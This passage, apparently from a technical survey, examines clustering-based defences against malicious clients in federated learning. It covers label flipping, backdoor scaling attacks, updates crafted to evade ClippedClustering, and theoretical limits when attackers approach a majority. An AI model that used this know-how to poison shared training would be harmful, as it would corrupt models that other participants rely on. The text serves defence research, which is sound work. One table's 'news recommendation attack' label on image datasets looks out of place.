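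The honest and malicious clients' errors differ more in size as the model improves. If the probabilities are 0.95 for cat, 0.04 for dog and 0.01 for horse, the honest client's errors are no larger than 0.05 in size, but the malicious client's are 0.95 for cat and −0.96 for dog. Jebreel and colleagues found that the gradients for the two classes involved in an attack remained larger than those for the other classes throughout training. This also fits Auror's earlier test of label flipping, in which all 64 indicative parameters were in the final layer.

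To measure the effect, Jebreel and colleagues had one client train ResNet18 honestly, then relabel its cat images as dogs and train again. The angle between the honest and malicious updates was 0.41 degrees over the whole model, 69 degrees over the output layer, and 115 degrees over the parameters of the cat and dog output neurons. It was only 18 degrees for the other output neurons.

The whole update was so uninformative because the output layer contributed very little to its length. The honest update had a length of 351,123, while the output layer's part had a length of only 73. Even if the attack had reversed that part, the whole update would have turned by only about 0.02 degrees. A server that compares whole updates by cosine similarity can therefore barely detect changes in the layer where label flipping is clearest.

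This measurement compared two updates from one client, both computed on the same images. Updates from different honest clients would also differ because of their data, so the contrast would be less clear to the server. However, plots of many clients show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, when clients had somewhat different mixes of classes, the groups were very hard to tell apart using whole updates or even the full output layer, but the two relevant neurons still separated them more clearly.

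The server doesn't need to know in advance which classes the attackers have chosen. In LFighter it works as follows:

1. For each client, measure the length of the gradient for each output neuron.
2. Add up these lengths over all the clients and pick the two neurons with the largest totals.
3. Represent each client by its gradients for those two neurons alone.
4. Split the clients into two groups with k-means.

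LFighter then uses both the size and the density of the groups to decide which one to discard. If each client has examples of only one class, honest clients with different classes form separate groups, so LFighter replaces k-means with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that determines the number of groups itself.

LFighter's main limitation is its narrow focus. An attacker that writes its own update could leave the output layer looking ordinary and change other layers instead. Attackers that flip several pairs of classes at once would affect more than the two neurons the server examines. The method suits the attack Jebreel and colleagues designed it for, data poisoning in which clients change one class's labels and otherwise train normally.

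### Projecting updates and dropping the fixed number of groups

If the type of attack is unknown, the server can instead look for the directions in which the clients' updates differ most. EnCAgg, the 2026 defence by Zhang and colleagues, does this with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the updates are most spread out, then the one at right angles to it with the next greatest spread. The server records each update's position along these two directions, so a vector with millions of entries becomes a point on a plane.

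The server then groups the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for crowded areas. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours:

1. Find each point that has at least the minimum number of neighbours within the radius.
2. Start a group from one of these points and add all its neighbours.
3. If any of the added points also has enough neighbours, add those too, and continue until the group stops growing.
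4. Repeat from another such point that does not yet have a group. Label any points left over at the end as noise.

Zhang and colleagues abandoned a fixed count of two groups because, in their model, each malicious client decides every round whether to attack or send an honest update. If none attacks, k-means still divides the clients and the server discards honest updates. If many attack, the larger group may be malicious. DBSCAN can return a single group when all the updates are similar, and it can label a few isolated attackers as noise without grouping other clients with them.

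DBSCAN also tends to label honest clients with unusual data as noise. EnCAgg therefore keeps the noise points at first and uses a small neural network to generate artificial points around the edge of the honest group. When the server runs DBSCAN again, these points can connect unusual honest clients to the group. The server discards the artificial points before it averages the real updates.

Attackers could exploit the same chaining by sending a series of updates, each within the radius of the next, so that a group that starts with honest clients can grow to include all the malicious updates. To prevent this, EnCAgg limits how far group members can be from clients that the server already knows to be honest. It also uses those clients to set the radius and to recognise the honest group, so even with density-based clustering, the server must still decide which group to trust.

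The projection works only if the attack is among the main ways the updates differ. Jebreel and colleagues also plotted the first two principal components, and their plots of whole ResNet18 updates did not reveal the label-flipping clients. EnCAgg targets attackers that write their updates directly and may change many parameters, which makes a visible gap more likely. For an attack that makes a small change to two classes, the server would do better to select the relevant layer before projecting.

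### Comparing updates that the server is not meant to see

All these methods examine individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, 2021) describes robust aggregation as generally incompatible with this kind of privacy protection, because robust methods need either individual updates or calculations more complicated than a sum.

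Velicheti compromises by putting clients into small random groups, averaging the updates securely within each group and letting the server filter the averages. This hides individual updates, but one malicious client can contaminate its whole group's average. If 20% of clients are malicious and each group has five members, only about 0.8⁵ = 33% of the groups have no malicious client. Most of the averages are contaminated, even though four-fifths of the clients are honest. With groups of two, 64% have no malicious client, but each client's update is mixed with only one other.

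Sattler and colleagues suggest a way to hide updates from the server that takes less computation. Before sending their updates, all clients shuffle the entries in the same secret order. Shuffling doesn't change the updates' lengths or the cosine similarities between them, so the server can still cluster and average them, and the clients then unshuffle the result. But every client must know the secret, so any one of them could reveal it to the server. The server also cannot use a method like LFighter if the shuffling hides which entries belong to the output layer.

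Keeping updates more confidential requires more infrastructure. In *MUDGUARD*, several servers jointly calculate the similarities between encrypted updates and group the clients with DBSCAN. *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lets a single server, without seeing individual updates, filter out those with a negative cosine similarity to a reference update. This requires a small clean dataset to produce the reference and a separate body to distribute cryptographic keys. Hiding the updates doesn't by itself remove the need for an honest majority. Picek, Laoutaris and Liang note in a later account of MUDGUARD that FLAME and EIFFeL, which also keep updates confidential, still assume one.

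The system by Lesaignoux and colleagues compares each update with the mean of all the updates. Its server sees every update in the clear, so clients have no privacy from the server, but they do get proof that it split them according to the published rule and averaged the right group.

Each client publishes a cryptographic commitment to its update, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The server then publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which let others check that a calculation is correct without seeing the numbers in it. These proofs cover the similarity calculations, the division of clients at a fixed threshold, and the final average. Outsiders do not learn how many clients the server rejected, so attackers have less information for adjusting their next attempt.

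Such proofs are much easier to produce for multiplication and comparison than for division and square roots, so the system rewrites the test for inclusion. For an update u of length 1, the mean w and a positive threshold h, the condition that their cosine similarity is at least h becomes

u · w ≥ 0 and (u · w)² ≥ h² ‖w‖²

This gives the same answer without dividing by a length. Comparing each update only with the mean also reduces computation, since 100 clients require 100 similarities instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair.

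Lesaignoux and colleagues report that, at the scale they tested, the server could produce the proofs and others could check them within minutes, although the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. On a dataset of handwritten characters with 30 clients, the fixed threshold classified every client correctly under five of six attacks. Under the sixth, which was optimised to stay close to honest updates, accuracy fell from about 91% with 10% of the clients malicious to 81% with 40%. The accuracy tests did not include the optional version with one-dimensional k-means. The proofs certify only that the server followed the rule, so they remain valid even if the rule keeps a malicious client.

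## Why is the larger group taken to be the honest one?

Clustering gives the server two unlabeled lists of clients, whatever it compares. Swapping the names A and B leaves J unchanged, so k-means does not identify which group is benign. The server needs another basis for trusting one of them, and under the size rule it trusts the larger group.

Shen and colleagues justified the rule with the example of a company that bribes people to rate its products highly on a shopping website. The company can bribe only some of the customers, so most raters remain honest. Newer defences also assume an honest majority, sometimes without listing the assumption. *GShield* (2025) claims to protect against attackers without prior knowledge of them, clean data or assumptions about how the clients' data are distributed. But it presumes that the dominant, densest cluster of updates is benign, so if attackers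 formed that cluster, it would learn what counts as normal from their updates.

### Two premises

The size rule keeps exactly the honest clients when two premises hold:

1. Honest clients outnumber malicious ones.
2. The split follows the line between them, with every honest client in one group and every malicious client in the other.

These two conditions are together sufficient, because the honest clients then form the larger of the two groups. Both are also necessary, because the server keeps exactly the honest clients only if they make up the whole of the larger group.

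The method needs both an honest majority and a correct split. If seven malicious clients send −1 and three honest clients send 1, k-means separates them perfectly, but the server keeps the seven and discards every honest update. An honest majority doesn't help if the split is wrong. In the earlier example of badly chosen starting centres, k-means separated three unusual honest clients from everyone else, so the larger group contained every attacker.

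If a server can accept losing some honest clients, the split can be inexact as long as all the malicious clients fall in the smaller group, which the server discards. It still needs an honest majority, because the larger group contains more than half of all clients, and if everyone in it is honest, most clients are honest. Better clustering can therefore help separate malicious clients from honest ones, but it can't make up for the lack of an honest majority.

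The second premise can also fail when there are too few malicious clients. Shen and colleagues write that Auror works only if the number of malicious clients is below n/2 and above a minimum that depends on the dataset. Below that minimum, the attack may change the parameters too little to produce a visible gap.

### Two worlds with the same updates

A cleverer rule cannot do without the honest majority either, if the updates are all it has to go on. Suppose that clients 1 to 5 send 1 for some parameter and clients 6 to 10 send −1. At least two situations could produce these updates:

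- In world A, clients 1 to 5 are honest and their data call for an update of 1. Clients 6 to 10 are malicious.
- In world B, clients 6 to 10 are honest and their data call for an update of −1. Clients 1 to 5 are malicious.

The server receives the same ten numbers from the same ten clients in both worlds, so any fixed rule returns the same result, x. Its error is |x − 1| in world A and |x + 1| in world B. These errors add up to at least 2 whatever x is, so the rule is off by at least 1 in one of the worlds. A rule that picks one of the two groups is off by 2 in the world where it picks the wrong one. If the clients send L and −L instead, the errors add up to at least 2L, which can be as large as the attackers like. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two worlds still add up to at least 2L.

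Watching the clients for many rounds doesn't help identify the honest group, because malicious clients can keep behaving as honest clients with different data would. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) shows that if half or more of the clients may be malicious, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that a complete training run produces a model within any fixed distance of the one that best suits the honest clients.

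The honest group can't be reliably recognised by its spread or shape, because each malicious client can compute an honest update from its own data and add the same large vector that all the other attackers add. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives the example of 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, followed by the same three numbers with a large constant λ added to each. The two halves have the same size, spread and shape. In label flipping, a client that trains normally on altered labels sends exactly what an honest client with those labels would send. In the earlier example of people who disagree about whether glasses are attractive, both halves were honest, but an attacker could produce the same updates by relabelling photographs.

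Real attackers may copy less carefully. Davies and Gather point out that if one of the shifted numbers is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the symmetry is no longer exact, and one can build a rule that does not fail on that sample. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) uses a more practical clue, which is that colluding clients often send almost identical updates, whereas updates from honest clients with non-IID data vary. Its defence lowers a client's score if its nearest neighbours are suspiciously similar. This can catch careless attackers, but not those who reproduce the natural variation. *PRODIGY* still assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

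### When most clients are malicious

A malicious majority is even harder to exclude. Suppose seven malicious clients send −1, as honest clients with different data might, while three honest clients send 1. The server would receive the same updates if the seven were honest and the three malicious. Any rule that can handle three malicious clients among ten must accept the seven updates of −1 in that case, so it also accepts them when the seven are the attackers.

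If the two groups were equal in size, a rule might pick the honest one by luck, but a rule that can withstand a 30% malicious share is certain to fail against this attack when the share is 70%. Keeping the smaller group instead would only make the rule fail when most clients are honest, which is presumably the more common case.

### What the server might know besides the updates

The argument applies only to rules that use nothing but the updates, because any other information may distinguish the two worlds. In the system that Zhang and colleagues describe, the server already knows that some clients are honest. These number at least two and at most half of all the honest clients. If the server knows that client 3 is honest, it can rule out world B. It can similarly use a small set of trusted data to tell which world it is in.

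Knowing the range of plausible values also helps, though less. Davies and Gather note that a rule can use this knowledge to keep its result from moving arbitrarily far. The attackers could still push the result to the wrong end of the range.

The server could also keep both groups' averages as candidates instead of choosing one. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) describe the same symmetry for datasets in which half of the points are fake, and suggest that such symmetries may be the only real obstacle. They therefore let an algorithm return a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. They prove that this is possible for estimating an average even when the real data are a minority, with an error that grows roughly as 1/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is real. A two-group split already produces a list of two candidates,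 the averages of its groups. An honest majority is needed only to choose between them, which the server must do to produce a single shared model.

### The breakdown point

Robust statistics has a much older version of this limit. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 dissertation. It is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move a rule's result arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the average of n inputs and one half for the median. Davies and Gather prove that one half is the highest possible value for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning one whose result moves by c whenever every input moves by c.

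Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives the reason in one equation. Take an even number of updates and let r be the rule's result. Adding c to every update in the first half gives a new result, r₁. Subtracting c from every update in the second half instead gives another, r₂. The two altered lists are identical except that every entry in one is c higher than in the other, so

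r₁ − r₂ = c

At least one of the two results must therefore be at least c/2 away from r, even though only half of the updates changed. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the rule breaks down. In general, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ bad updates are enough to break any translation-equivariant rule, for example five out of ten or six out of eleven.

The condition on the rule is necessary because a useless rule that always returns 0 never breaks down. K-means with the size rule meets the condition, since adding the same vector to every update moves the groups and their centres together. Clustering by cosine similarity doesn't, because the angles between updates are measured from zero and change when every update shifts. The two-worlds argument covers both kinds of rule.

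Such a rule can achieve one half at best, and k-means with the size rule achieves far less. Suppose eight honest clients send 1 and two malicious clients send 100 and −200. The split with the lowest J puts −200 in a group of its own and leaves 100 with the honest clients. The larger group then averages 12 instead of 1, while the median of all ten values is still 1. The attackers can make the average as large as they like by scaling up both of their values. Adding honest clients reduces the error, but the attackers can offset this by sending larger values, so two malicious clients can break the unclipped method however many clients there are.

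### The error that no rule can avoid

A rule can stay below its breakdown point and still be quite wrong. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how wrong with a property called (f, κ)-robustness. Here f is the number of malicious clients that the rule must withstand. Take any set S of n − f clients, and write h for the average of their updates and V for their variance, the average squared distance of their updates from h. The rule, F, is (f, κ)-robust if

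‖F(u₁, …, uₙ) − h‖² ≤ κV

for every possible list of updates and every such set S. The server doesn't know who is honest, so the guarantee has to hold for every set of clients that could be the honest ones. The factor κ says how large the squared error can be compared with the honest clients' own variance. A smaller κ is better.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Their proof applies the two-worlds argument to an honest majority. Suppose there are 20 clients, f is 5, and 15 clients send 0 while five send 1. If the 15 are the honest clients, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could also be the five that sent 1 and ten of those that sent 0. Their average would then be 1/3 and their variance 2/9. The rule would still return 0, so its squared error would be 1/9, which is half the variance. So no rule can have a κ below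 0.5 in this case, which equals 5/(20 − 10).

The same construction fails completely when f is n/2 or more. There would then be enough clients sending 1 to make up the entire honest set, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1.

The following table shows this lower bound for 20 clients and the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues prove for three rules. The value for Krum is for a slightly modified version of the rule.

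| f | Lowest possible κ | Trimmed mean | Krum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 148.5 | 33 | 121 |

The last three columns are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller. The lower bound is also a worst case, but no rule can avoid it. Since κ applies to the squared error, a κ of 4.5 means the result can be about 2.1 times as far from the honest average as the honest updates typically are. The lower bound more than doubles when f goes from 8 to 9 and has no finite value at 10.

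How much this matters depends on the clients' data. If all the honest clients send the same update, V is zero and a robust rule makes no error. If their data differ, some of the error persists through training. Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, which would be zero at a perfect stopping point. After T rounds of gradient descent, it is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T, where G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients. More rounds don't reduce the 4κG² term.

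Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Suppose up to f of n clients may be malicious. To guarantee a model within a distance ε of the best one, the honest clients must be redundant, meaning that removing up to f clients from any group of n − f honest ones moves the best model by at most ε. They prove this even for a server that knows each client's complete error function, which is far more than an update reveals. When all the clients have the same data distribution, the condition holds with ε equal to zero, but they note that this is rare in practice.

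Differences between clients can also lower the breakdown point itself. Suppose that the variance of the honest gradients can be as large as B² times the squared length of their average. The squared error can then reach κB² times that squared length, so if κB² is 1 or more, the error can be large enough to cancel the honest average altogether. With the lowest possible κ, avoiding this requires

f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

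*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee a useful result beyond this limit. The limit is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1 and one sixth when B is 2. An honest majority is therefore always necessary, but when clients vary enough, no rule can guarantee a useful result from an honest majority alone.

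### Clustering rules that come with a guarantee

Most two-group methods have no guarantee of this kind. Li and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of ClippedClustering to future work. Plain k-means with the size rule cannot have such a guarantee against two malicious clients among ten, as the example with 100 and −200 shows. The eight honest updates all equal 1, so their variance is zero and a robust rule would have to return exactly 1 for any κ, but k-means returns 12.

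Clipping the updates first doesn't necessarily fix this. In the same 2025 paper, Allouah and his co-authors prove that capping every update at a fixed length removes the guarantee of even a robust rule. If all the honest clients send the same update of length 10, the rule must return that update, but it can't if the server has already shortened every update to length 5. They instead set the cap based on the updates received. With 20 clients and f equal to 5, their method shortens the seven longest updates to the length of the eighth longest, which raises the guaranteed κ by only 1.

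It is possible to derive a rule with a guarantee from clustering, as Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, show. They look for one tight group of n − f updates and treat the other f as outliers, which don't have to resemble each other. Finding the best group is NP-hard, so they use an approximation:

1. For each update, find the n − f updates closest to it, including itself.
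2. Add up their squared distances from that update.
3. Choose the update with the lowest total and average the n − f updates around it.

The total is never more than twice the best possible. In the example with 100 and −200, setting f to 2 makes the server keep the eight honest updates, whose total is zero, and return 1. The guaranteed κ is 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², which gives the same three values as the trimmed mean in the table. This method discards only f updates, while the trimmed mean discards 2f values for each parameter. With 20 clients and f equal to 5, this method averages 15 updates, while the trimmed mean averages 10 values for each parameter.

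Even with the guarantee, the method can still pick the wrong updates. Yi and colleagues describe 11 clients, four of them malicious, whose updates are consistent with two opposite attacks. The malicious updates could sit off-centre among the honest ones (a "sneak attack") or surround them (a "siege attack"). The 11 updates are the same in both cases, and any rule that beats plain averaging in one does worse than averaging in the other.

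One proposed solution has the clients use their own data to choose between two models. The server makes one model by averaging a tight group of n − f updates and the other by averaging all the updates outside a tight group of f. The clients test both on fresh examples and vote. The server offers only two candidates because, with more, honest votes could split between similar models and let the attackers win.

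Yi and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters with 35 clients, 14 of them malicious, and IID data. Across six attacks, the lowest accuracy was 62% for one version and 61% for the other, compared with 20% for the best existing rule they tested and 2% for the coordinate-wise median. These results were obtained with voting, and they leave a theoretical guarantee for the method with voting to future work. The vote also needs an honest majority, because malicious clients can vote for the worse model.

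### Misjudging the number of malicious clients

All of these guarantees depend on f, which the server has to choose without knowing m, the actual number of malicious clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out how much harm a wrong choice does.

If f is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the server uses a trimmed mean with f equal to 5, but six of the 20 clients are malicious and send 1,000 while the honest ones send 1. The server drops the five highest and five lowest values, leaving one 1,000 and nine 1s, whose mean is 100.9.

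If f is too high, the error stays limited but is larger than it has to be. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest possible κ is then

f / (n − m − f)

With 20 clients, two of them malicious, the lower bound on κ is 0.125 if the server sets f to 2, 0.385 if it sets f to 5, and 1 if it sets f to 9. Preparing for nine attackers when there are two therefore makes the bound eight times as large. Krum provably comes within a factor of 84 of this bound if the server first replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours. Because that factor is so large, the result is more useful for understanding how the error grows than for estimating its size.

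The drawback of caution is that a rule that can withstand f malicious clients must sometimes ignore f honest ones. In the earlier kangaroo example, all ten clients are honest, but three send 5 and seven send 0. A robust rule with f equal to 3 has to return 0, because the seven clients that send 0 could be the only honest ones.

A two-group split has the same problem even though the server doesn't need f, because the size rule discards the smaller group however large it is, up to just under half of the clients. In the kangaroo example, k-means puts the three unusual clients in their own group, and the server discards them without estimating that three clients were malicious.

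## What happens as the malicious share approaches one half?

The size rule discards the smaller group whoever is in it, so its result changes abruptly once the malicious clients form the larger one. Suppose that m of ten clients are malicious and send −1 for some parameter, while the honest clients send 1. The plain average is then

((10 − m) − m) / 10 = 1 − 2m/10

With only two different values, k-means separates the two kinds of client perfectly, and the size rule gives the following results.

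| Malicious clients | Plain average | Size rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | tie |
| 6 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.4 | −1 |

With up to m = 4 malicious clients, the size rule removes all the harm. At m = 6, it discards every honest update and moves the parameter a full step in the wrong direction. Plain averaging also moves it the wrong way, but only a fifth as far, because it still includes the four honest updates. The size rule therefore does more harm than plain averaging once the malicious share exceeds one half.

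The coordinate-wise median has the same weakness. Its value is 1 at m = 4, 0 at m = 5 and −1 at m = 6. By the earlier two-worlds argument, no rule that uses only the updates can do well both when the malicious share is below one half and when it is above.

At m = 5 the groups are the same size, so the server needs another way to choose. If it keeps the group k-means lists first, the choice may depend on the random starting centres, and the server may move the parameter by 1 in one round and by −1 in the next. Auror marks a group as suspicious only if it has fewer than n/2 clients, so in a tie it marks neither group and keeps all ten clients. The average is then 0, so the parameter doesn't move. But keeping everyone also removes the protection against large values. If the five malicious clients send −100 instead of −1, the average is −49.5.

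With an odd number of clients, the two groups can't be the same size, but the reversal is just as abrupt. With 11 clients, the result of the size rule changes from 1 to −1 when the number of malicious clients rises from five to six.

### The margin for sorting errors

Real updates vary, so some honest clients may land in the group with the malicious ones. Suppose there are h honest and m malicious clients, and e of the honest ones land in the wrong group. The groups then have h − e and m + e members. They are the same size when

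e = (h − m) / 2

and any further error makes the malicious clients' group the larger one. Since h = n − m, the tie comes at e = n/2 − m, so each honest client that turns malicious reduces the margin by one.

With 20 clients, five of them malicious, six of the 15 honest clients must be misplaced in the malicious group to reverse the choice between groups. With nine malicious clients, misplacing two of the 11 honest clients is enough.

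To see how this affects reliability, suppose that each honest client independently has a 10% chance of landing in the wrong group, the malicious clients always stay together, and the server breaks ties at random. The last two columns of the table give the average result for a parameter where honest clients send 1 and malicious clients send −1. The server sorts clients by their whole updates, so it can misplace a client even though this parameter alone would distinguish honest clients from malicious ones.

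| Malicious clients out of 20 | Errors for a tie | Errors for a reversal | Chance of a tie | Chance of a reversal | Average result, size rule | Average result, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 3% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 10% | 3% | 0.89 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 23% | 11% | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 38% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.1 |

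The sorting is equally good in every row, but the size rule loses most of its benefit between seven and nine malicious clients. With nine, it does hardly better than plain averaging, although most clients are still honest. The method therefore becomes less reliable well before the malicious share reaches one half.

Honest clients with similar unusual data are likely to be put in the wrong group together. Rounds with many errors are therefore more common than the table shows, because it assumes that errors are independent.

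Malicious clients can also be placed in the honest group. This makes a reversal less likely because it makes that group larger, but the server then includes the malicious updates in the average.

### When a wrong choice outlasts its round

If the server keeps the group with the malicious clients in one round, excluding those clients in the next round doesn't undo the damage, because all clients then start from the model that the earlier round produced.

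Suppose the best value for a parameter is 10, and each honest round covers a tenth of the remaining distance. If the parameter is at 9 and malicious clients capture one round with an update of −10, it falls to −1 and needs 23 honest rounds to return to 9. Attackers who capture one round in every 24 can therefore stop the parameter from making lasting progress beyond 9. If the server caps updates at 0.1, the length of an honest update at that point, the parameter falls only to 8.9 and recovers in one round.

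Even a small chance of capture in each round adds up over a long training run. In the example with 20 clients, counting half of the ties as captures, the chance per round is about 0.7% with five malicious clients and 23% with eight. Over 600 rounds, five malicious clients would capture four or five rounds on average. With eight, the chance of at least one capture in the first ten rounds is 92%.

A captured round may also make the next round's updates easier to separate, because pushing a nearly converged model off course gives honest clients' updates a common direction again. This could help the server recover, provided that the honest group is large enough for the size rule to keep it.

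### Permanent bans

A server that can recognise clients across rounds could permanently exclude the discarded group. This would remove the malicious clients if the split is correct, but a wrong split would remove honest clients and raise the malicious share among those that remain.

Suppose that nine of 20 clients are malicious and two honest clients are sorted into their group. The server keeps these 11 and permanently bans the other nine, who are all honest. The malicious share rises from 45% to 82% in one round, and sorting clients more accurately in later rounds can no longer help. If the server had excluded the nine for only one round, the next round would again have started with 11 honest clients and nine malicious ones.

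The share can also creep up while the attackers behave well, because k-means always returns two groups. A server that always bans the smaller one will keep banning clients with unusual data. If b of these bans hit honest clients and none hit malicious ones, the malicious share becomes

m / (n − b)

If the server bans b honest clients and none of the m malicious ones, the malicious share of the remaining clients reaches one half when b = n − 2m, where n is the original number of clients. With six malicious clients out of 20, this happens after the server bans two honest clients in each of four rounds. The attackers only have to send ordinary updates until then.

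In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the server ignore suspected clients for one round only. They point out that malicious clients may attack only in some rounds, and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

In *DROP* (2025), the server gives each client a reputation score and updates it after each round's clustering, so it doesn't judge a client on one round alone. This is meant for rounds in which malicious clients happen to outnumber honest ones. It relies on their overall share being below 50%, so that over many rounds the server should keep honest clients more often than malicious ones.

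This is still true in the 20-client example with nine malicious clients, where the server would keep an honest client in 57% of rounds and a malicious one in 49%. Reliably telling individual clients apart from such a small difference would take hundreds of rounds, and the captured rounds would damage the model in the meantime.

### Tests with malicious shares up to 47.5%

Many evaluations use malicious shares well below one half. Auror's tests stopped at 30%, Dou and colleagues use 30% by default, and Li and colleagues use 25%. In the 20-client example, a 25% share leaves a margin of five errors, so a good result there is weak evidence of how the method would perform at 45%.

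Li and colleagues also varied the malicious share, using federated averaging on IID CIFAR-10 data. The cosine split without clipping was already vulnerable to three of their attacks when one client in 20 was malicious. ClippedClustering tolerated higher shares under most attacks, but label flipping affected it more as the share grew.

They then designed an attack specifically for ClippedClustering, in which malicious updates stay just close enough to the largest honest group to join it. When clients with IID data sent single gradients, the method tolerated a malicious share of up to 15% with little loss. Above 25%, the model's error fluctuated or even grew during training, although honest clients were still a clear majority.

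Dou and colleagues tested their defence, SafeFL, with up to 40% of clients malicious. Its server relies on the largest group twice. For the first 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, it clusters the clients' models with k-means and averages those in the largest group. It uses the resulting series of shared models to construct 100 artificial training examples. From then on, it measures the error of each client's model on these examples. In the version called SafeFL-CL, the server clusters the errors with mean shift, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, and again keeps the largest group.

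The test had 100 clients with moderately non-IID data. The table gives the percentage of clients that each method classified correctly. In the trim attack, malicious clients optimise their updates to shift the aggregated result as far as possible. In the scaling attack, they plant a backdoor and enlarge their updates. In FLDetector, the server predicts each client's model from its earlier ones and flags clients whose models repeatedly differ from the prediction. FLAME uses HDBSCAN.

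| Method and attack | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFL-CL, trim | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| SafeFL-CL, scaling | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FLDetector, trim | 96 | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| FLDetector, scaling | 96 | 98 | 100 | 75 |
| FLAME, scaling | 69 | 78 | 84 | 89 |

With 40 malicious clients among 100, SafeFL-CL made at most three errors per round on average, well below the ten misplaced honest clients that would make the two groups equal in size. Under the scaling attack, FLDetector made no errors when 30% of clients were malicious but 25 errors at 40%, so a test that stopped at 30% would have missed this failure.

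FLAME wrongly flagged 43% of clients when none were malicious. A method that flags so many clients will be right more often when more of them are malicious, so FLAME's apparent improvement as the malicious share grows is misleading.

These percentages are averages over all rounds, so they can hide rounds in which the server mistook the malicious group for the honest one. Dou and colleagues tried a version of SafeFL with k-means in both steps, and under the scaling attack at a 30% share it classified 79% of clients correctly. It could have misclassified 21% of clients in every round, or sorted them perfectly in most rounds and swapped the two groups completely in about a fifth of them. The second case would be much more dangerous, because in the swapped rounds the server would average only malicious updates.

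The highest malicious share that a method has withstood with an honest majority is often given as 47.5%. The figure comes from *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which reported that its defence, MUD-HoG, lost only about 1% in accuracy at that share. With 40 clients, 19 would be malicious and 21 honest, so under the size rule a single misplaced honest client would produce a tie.

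MUD-HoG, however, does more than split clients into two groups. For each client, the server keeps the average of its last few updates and the sum of all its updates. The server first looks for clients whose recent average points away from the median client's, which exposes those that reverse the signs of their updates. It then clusters the remaining recent averages with DBSCAN to find clients that add random noise. The sum shows a client's accumulated influence on the model, which can reveal a consistent aim.

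Averaging each client's updates over several rounds reduces sorting errors. If honest updates vary independently from round to round, averaging nine of them cuts the random variation to a third, while an attack repeated every round keeps its full strength. This is probably why MUD-HoG could work with such a small honest majority. MUD-HoG assumes that malicious clients attack in every round because averaging would weaken the signal from occasional attacks. The server must also be able to recognise returning clients.

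The 47.5% figure covers four kinds of attack: reversed signs, added noise, label flipping for one class, and label flipping for several classes. Gupta and colleagues left out backdoors. They also tested mixtures of all four kinds, which may be easier to handle than one coordinated attack, because if the malicious clients split into several smaller groups, none is likely to be nearly as large as the honest group, even when their combined share is close to one half.

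### Tests at one half and above

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) gives results for ten clients, five of them malicious. When the malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates, plain averaging was 9.8% accurate on MNIST and 10.0% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Random guessing among ten classes would do about as well, which fits the example at the start of this section, where five clients on each side cancel out. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 1.9%, well below chance, so the malicious updates did more than cancel the honest ones. Clustering clients by loss, a measure of a model's error, kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 65.5%.

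Zhang and colleagues tested the size rule with a malicious majority. They compared malicious shares of 10% and 60% for DPFLA and FLGuardian. FLGuardian applies k-means to measurements from each layer of the network and also accepts the larger group. Each of the 20 clients sent the gradient from one batch of data per round. The second attack in the table shifts honest updates slightly against their average direction, and the third searches for the most harmful update within a limited distance of the honest ones. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

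| Dataset and attack | FLGuardian, 10% malicious | FLGuardian, 60% | DPFLA, 60% | Plain averaging, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, news recommendation attack | 98.04 | 11.46 | 12.81 | 12.65 |
| MNIST, small shift | 97.58 | 72.41 | 77.55 | 88.79 |
| MNIST, limited distance | 98.22 | 76.74 | 72.60 | 87.55 |
| CIFAR-10, news recommendation attack | 80.02 | 9.12 | 2.59 | 5.73 |
| CIFAR-10, small shift | 80.38 | 16.56 | 17.07 | 16.84 |
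| CIFAR-10, limited distance | 80.12 | 16.58 | 16.87 | 15.60 |

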